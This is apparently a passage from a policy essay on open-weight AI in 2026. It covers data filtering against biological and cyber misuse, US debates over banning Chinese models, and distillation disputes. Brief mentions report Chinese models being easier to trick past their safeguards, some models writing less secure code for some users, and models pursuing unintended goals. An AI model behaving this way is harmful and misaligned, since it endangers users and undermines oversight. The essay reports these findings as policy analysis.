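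Many of the relevant models are public too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The review also suggests that data is only one of the obstacles to misuse. In a trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in another study, on computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA and regulating laboratories.

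### Why cybersecurity is harder

Withholding data is a less promising way to prevent hacking than to prevent biological misuse. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing much about how viruses spread, but a good programming model has to understand how software fails. Anthropic and Roland et al. warn that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to useful ones for any method to separate them.

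The results for the cybersecurity module in their experiment are inconclusive. The module held what the model had learned from security research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Ordinary code remained in the general training data, so removing the papers might make a model worse at discussing attacks but leave much of its skill at finding software flaws.

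Attackers can also replace withheld data more easily in hacking than in biology. Information about software flaws is widely available because defenders need it, and a model can practise on a simulated network and see at once whether an attack worked, whereas testing a change to a biological virus takes a laboratory and much more time. The clearest recent gains by open-weight models have been in hacking, where withholding data is least effective.

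## The dispute over restricting open weights, July to December 2026

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, so filtering can't change models that people have already downloaded. In July 2026 American officials considered restricting some of those models, all of them Chinese. The argument that followed was about trade and ownership as well as security.

### What the two governments considered

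The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that some officials nevertheless tried that year to stop American companies from using Chinese open models, and that colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked every proposal.

The efforts resumed after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model was well behind the best American ones at hacking, but it scored near the top of general rankings. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, says it cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on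 China* (2026), Kratsios called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to distilling covertly and on an industrial scale. Neither he nor Bessent objected to open weights themselves.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, says senior officials debated the options for weeks and backed off after an outcry from technology companies.

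| Option | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to supply listed Chinese developers with American goods, software or technology | Officials considered it in 2025 and 2026; they had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October |
| Sanctions | Restrict dealings with the developers | Bessent threatened them in July, then the administration backed off |
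| Cloud ban | Stop American cloud companies doing business with the developers | Officials discussed it, then backed off |
| Liability for hosts | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and paid for breaches | The White House considered an order in 2025 and dropped it |
| Official warning | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | Two security offices considered one in 2025 and dropped it |
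| Procurement ban | Keep Chinese models out of government | Agencies lost the use of DeepSeek in October; wider bills were before Congress |
| Limits on rented chips | Make it harder for Chinese companies to train models abroad | In force since 19 November |

By December the government had adopted a ban for its own agencies and a rule about chips, but private companies could still download Chinese models. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) raised the possibility that software firms and cloud providers would follow the government's example anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule.

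Two bills would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill would keep the models of ten Chinese companies out of the Department of Defense, along with "derivative models" that others make from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. If the hospital group had fine-tuned an Alibaba model to read its notes, it could not sell the result to a military hospital. With a different base model, the group might not know that the bill applied, because the supplier could have distilled that model from a Chinese one without saying so.

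China was also undecided. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentioned reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. A week earlier, Xi Jinping had called for openness in a speech, which some observers took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi next demanded security and control in the same speech.

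Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the state already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need to reach people, and the most capable models can need hardware costing millions of dollars. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems is more likely to change their minds about open releases, which bring Chinese companies foreign users, investors and staff. Beijing had not stopped the releases by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

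### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It does not mention China. It argues that open weights let a business use a cheap, specialised model for most work and pay for a leading model only when a task needs one. It also argues that customers can keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed systems would create single points of failure.

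The strongest argument for open weights is competition. Any company with servers can host an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Hugging Face is a good example for the argument from defence, because it used a Chinese open model to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers. A closed developer could also meet that need by relaxing its safeguards for verified security teams.

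The signatories also asked the government to invest in shared training datasets, computing power and tools, so they wanted public data as well as public weights. The letter doesn't specify who would govern the datasets or whether the people whose work is in them would have a say. If anyone could use the datasets, Microsoft and Nvidia would benefit more than a university with 50 chips.

Nearly 200 start-ups defended Chinese models more directly in a separate letter. CEPA quotes one founder, Suhail Doshi, who predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies.

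Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression. He argued that publishing weights is irrelevant to that fear, because the most dangerous model might be one a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services.

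Amodei's second fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought open weights might carry a higher risk here, but a ban on American businesses would not help, since they are unlikely to be the attackers. He asked for three other measures:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
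- Act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with China's participation.

He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that a capable model might soon help someone make a pandemic virus from materials that are easy to get, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well.

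Amodei's argument against a ban is sound, but his other measures would also reduce the supply of open weights, because the Chinese companies he wants to slow down publish many of the best open models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad. The article attributes both claims to unnamed people, who may want to exaggerate or play down the damage.

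By December Amodei had got part of what he had asked for. The government had tightened the chip rules and Anthropic had strengthened its own defences against distillation. Testing was still voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the government's scheme, introduced in August, left out open models.

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake.

| Speaker | Position | Commercial interest |
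|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the defence of open weights | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computers for running open models, though Google also sells closed ones |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but reportedly pressed for limits on Chinese rivals | Sells closed models and was planning to sell shares |
| Anthropic | Refused to sign; opposed a ban | Sells closed models and was planning to sell shares |
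| American start-ups | Defended access to Chinese models | Save money by using them |
| Moonshot and Zhipu | Publish their weights | Gain customers and investors abroad |

The report about OpenAI's lobbying comes from *The New York Times*, which is suing the company over copyright. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 23 July that he did not support a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The companies' commercial interests explain why they spoke up, but don't show who was right. Nvidia would profit from open weights even if they helped criminals, and less distillation would benefit Anthropic financially even if the practice were harmless.

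### Security, concentrated power and dependence

The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, released on 20 November, made the fullest case for restriction. It compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The November report says that Chinese models are already common across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open model competes with them on both price and performance. Its first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models people are running.

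The comparison with Huawei is useful but imperfect. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending engineers to thousands of masts, whereas the hospital group could download a different base model and fine-tune it on the notes it already has. A model on an isolated machine also can't send data to China, but it could still contain hidden flaws, which the committees say ordinary tests may miss.

Brookings objects that calls for restrictions usually come with little or no evidence of a threat to national security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) offers some evidence. It cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, which shows poor security. It also says that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. That is closer to what the committees fear, but it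 does not show that anybody made the models do this deliberately.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage investment in leading models, and that if they dominated, the state would end up providing AI. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what Windows did, and that companies then built Android and most cloud computing on top of it. Stout also doubts that Chinese companies are giving models away to destroy their competitors, because they could hardly raise the price of something they had already given away. This is true of published weights, but a company could keep its next model closed once customers relied on the earlier ones. The House committees believe that Chinese companies have already begun to charge for what they built up through free releases.

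Supporters of open weights worry about power as well as price. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, said that the leading closed developers were already a duopoly and wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* also warns of a few firms controlling the most advanced AI.

Other countries have a related worry about losing access to US models. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and later let allies back in. CEPA says allies still cannot see the standards in the August testing scheme and so cannot rule out another change. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner predicts that if the United States restricts its own open models, countries that want control over their AI will build on Chinese ones. Those countries would still depend partly on a foreign government, because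 Beijing could stop the next release.

### Who owns what a model writes

Anthropic had complained about distillation well before Kimi K3. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger operation, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

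At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the text used to train Alibaba's Qwen3, so it could not replace pretraining, but it is plenty for fine-tuning a model to reason or write code. People disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot denies distilling other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Even Ball doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

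Many people found the complaint hypocritical, because Anthropic had trained Claude on books and web pages without asking the people who wrote them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, put the joke "How the turn tables" in the headline. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, asked whether fair use, if it covers training on other people's work, also covers distillation. Developers often say that a model learns patterns from books instead of storing them, and a model that learns from Claude's answers does the same.

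Copyright gives closed developers little help. American law protects only works with a human author, so an answer that Claude writes by itself probably has no copyright. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms of service of AI coding tools, notes that Anthropic's terms assign outputs to the user, so Anthropic also gives up any claim of its own. Unlike a novelist who objects to training, Anthropic therefore has no copyright in Claude's answers to rely on.

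Developers could reply that distillation does more commercial damage, because a distilled model competes directly with the original, and American courts consider this when they decide whether copying is fair use. But a chatbot can also replace the forum whose answers it learned from, so if market harm makes distillation wrong, it also counts against some of the developers' own training.

Contract law helps AI developers more. Anthropic's customers agree not to use Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names breaks its agreement and deceives the seller. Most of the writers whose work Anthropic used had no agreement with it, but they had no chance to set terms because developers copied their work without asking. Some websites did have terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly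 copying its users' posts in breach of its user agreement, an allegation Anthropic disputed.

A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If a customer posts 10,000 of Claude's answers on a public forum and a Chinese developer's crawler copies them, the developer has made no promise to Anthropic. Its position is much like Anthropic's when Anthropic copied public web pages.

Trade secret law might also apply, since a company that hides a model's reasoning might claim it as a secret, but customers are meant to see the model's ordinary answers. In a presentation published by DePaul University's law school, Guan finds gaps in every area of law that might apply. Developers of leading models want to enforce their terms and protect their secrets. Start-ups want a right to study and imitate products, and writers want both groups to get their consent and pay them.

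Anthropic can therefore make both claims consistently only in a narrow form, that training on lawfully obtained material is fair and that getting material by fraud is not. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* drew a similar line between bought and pirated books. By that rule, the distillers were wrong to use false accounts, and Anthropic was wrong to use pirate websites. The broader claim, that a developer owns whatever its model writes and that nobody can stop the developer from training on what people write, has no good basis in contract or copyright.

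In the Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, Nick Vincent sees the resemblance as a reason for data creators and AI companies to form an alliance. AI companies sell text, as authors do, and both find it hard to stop buyers from copying it. Clear rules on which data people may use for training could protect both. Vincent imagines an American company that stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper, distilled model. New rules would stop the copying but require the company to pay $2 billion for past use of web data and $1 billion for the next year's data, leaving it $2 billion better off than without the rules.

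The company would lose money by supporting the rules if they saved less than $3 billion, or 60 percent, of the $5 billion. American rules would reliably make an American company pay its writers, but they might not stop a Chinese company from distilling the American company's model.

Closed developers can also protect themselves without helping writers. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new detection tools, limits on what customers can extract, and charges for some suspicious requests. Zhou reports that, according to the company, these measures left distillers able to extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. The company put the false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to accounts, up to 1,000 of every million honest customers could be wrongly flagged. Writers have no comparable tools, so they need the alliance more than Anthropic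 does.

Vincent proposes that writers bargain through collectives, with standard contracts that also cover training on a model's outputs. He admits that this conflicts with open knowledge. If a group of academics publishes free textbooks, the price of similar material sold by a collective may fall to nothing. He would still let communities give their work away, and he proposes a public list, updated through a democratic process, of material that anyone may use for training. A collective could then check the list before spending money on something AI companies can get for free.

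### Remedies and the copies already made

None of the proposed remedies can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The remedies differ in how much harder they make old copies to use and in whether they affect the next release.

| Remedy | Main effect | Effect on weights already copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stops companies or agencies from using or hosting certain models | Removes them from law-abiding businesses and large hosts |
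| Testing before release | Keeps a model off the market until it passes | None, unless regulators also test older models and order hosts to remove failures |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Rewards American developers for regular open releases | None directly, but users may switch to newer models |
| Licence with free speech protections | Requires permission to publish weights, with limits on the government's power to refuse | None |

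A ban faces legal obstacles. Stout notes that the Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, and Hugging Face still used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 the following year. The emergency powers law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Measures against services and business transactions have a better chance in court.

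MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would target the sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that rent out computers to run them. Most people use one or the other, and the government can give orders to both. MacCarthy accepts that some criminals would keep their copies, as some keep guns where guns are illegal. Suppose 10,000 businesses and 100 criminals use a model. If a ban makes 95 percent of the businesses and 10 percent of the criminals give it up, 9,500 businesses and 10 criminals stop using it. That might be worthwhile for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but hardly for one that people object to mainly because it is cheap.

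For that reason MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed a safety test, wherever they came from. Just Security's article also favours testing, and points out that China already screens AI models before companies offer them to the Chinese public. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) likewise rejects both a general ban and doing nothing. For open models, the tests would also have to cover versions altered for misuse, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

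Testing has to come before publication to be of much use. According to CEPA, developers in the voluntary scheme for closed models give the government access 30 days before release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so a 30-day review that began at the launch would have ended 19 days after the weights were published. An American law could keep an untested model from American customers, but only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have delayed the publication. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* similarly argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules American developers have to follow.

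The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting the leading American developers from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. The releases would give companies a reason to stop using Chinese models without forcing them to. But a developer could decline the offer or publish a model too old to attract users. Developers allowed to cooperate on security might also find it easier to cooperate on prices.

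A licensing system would go further than testing by making publication depend on the government's permission. Nobody knows whether American courts would treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must act quickly, go to court and prove the case there. Similar rules for weights would make it harder for officials to block a favoured company's rival by delaying its application. They would also put a heavy burden on the government when the danger is new and the evidence is secret.

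Just Security's article recommends taking complaints about distillation to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property. Anthropic would have to prove its accusation there, which it does not have to do when officials repeat it on social media. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet. Unless Congress changes the law, the commission could block a shipment of hard drives containing Kimi K3 but could not stop people in the US from downloading it.
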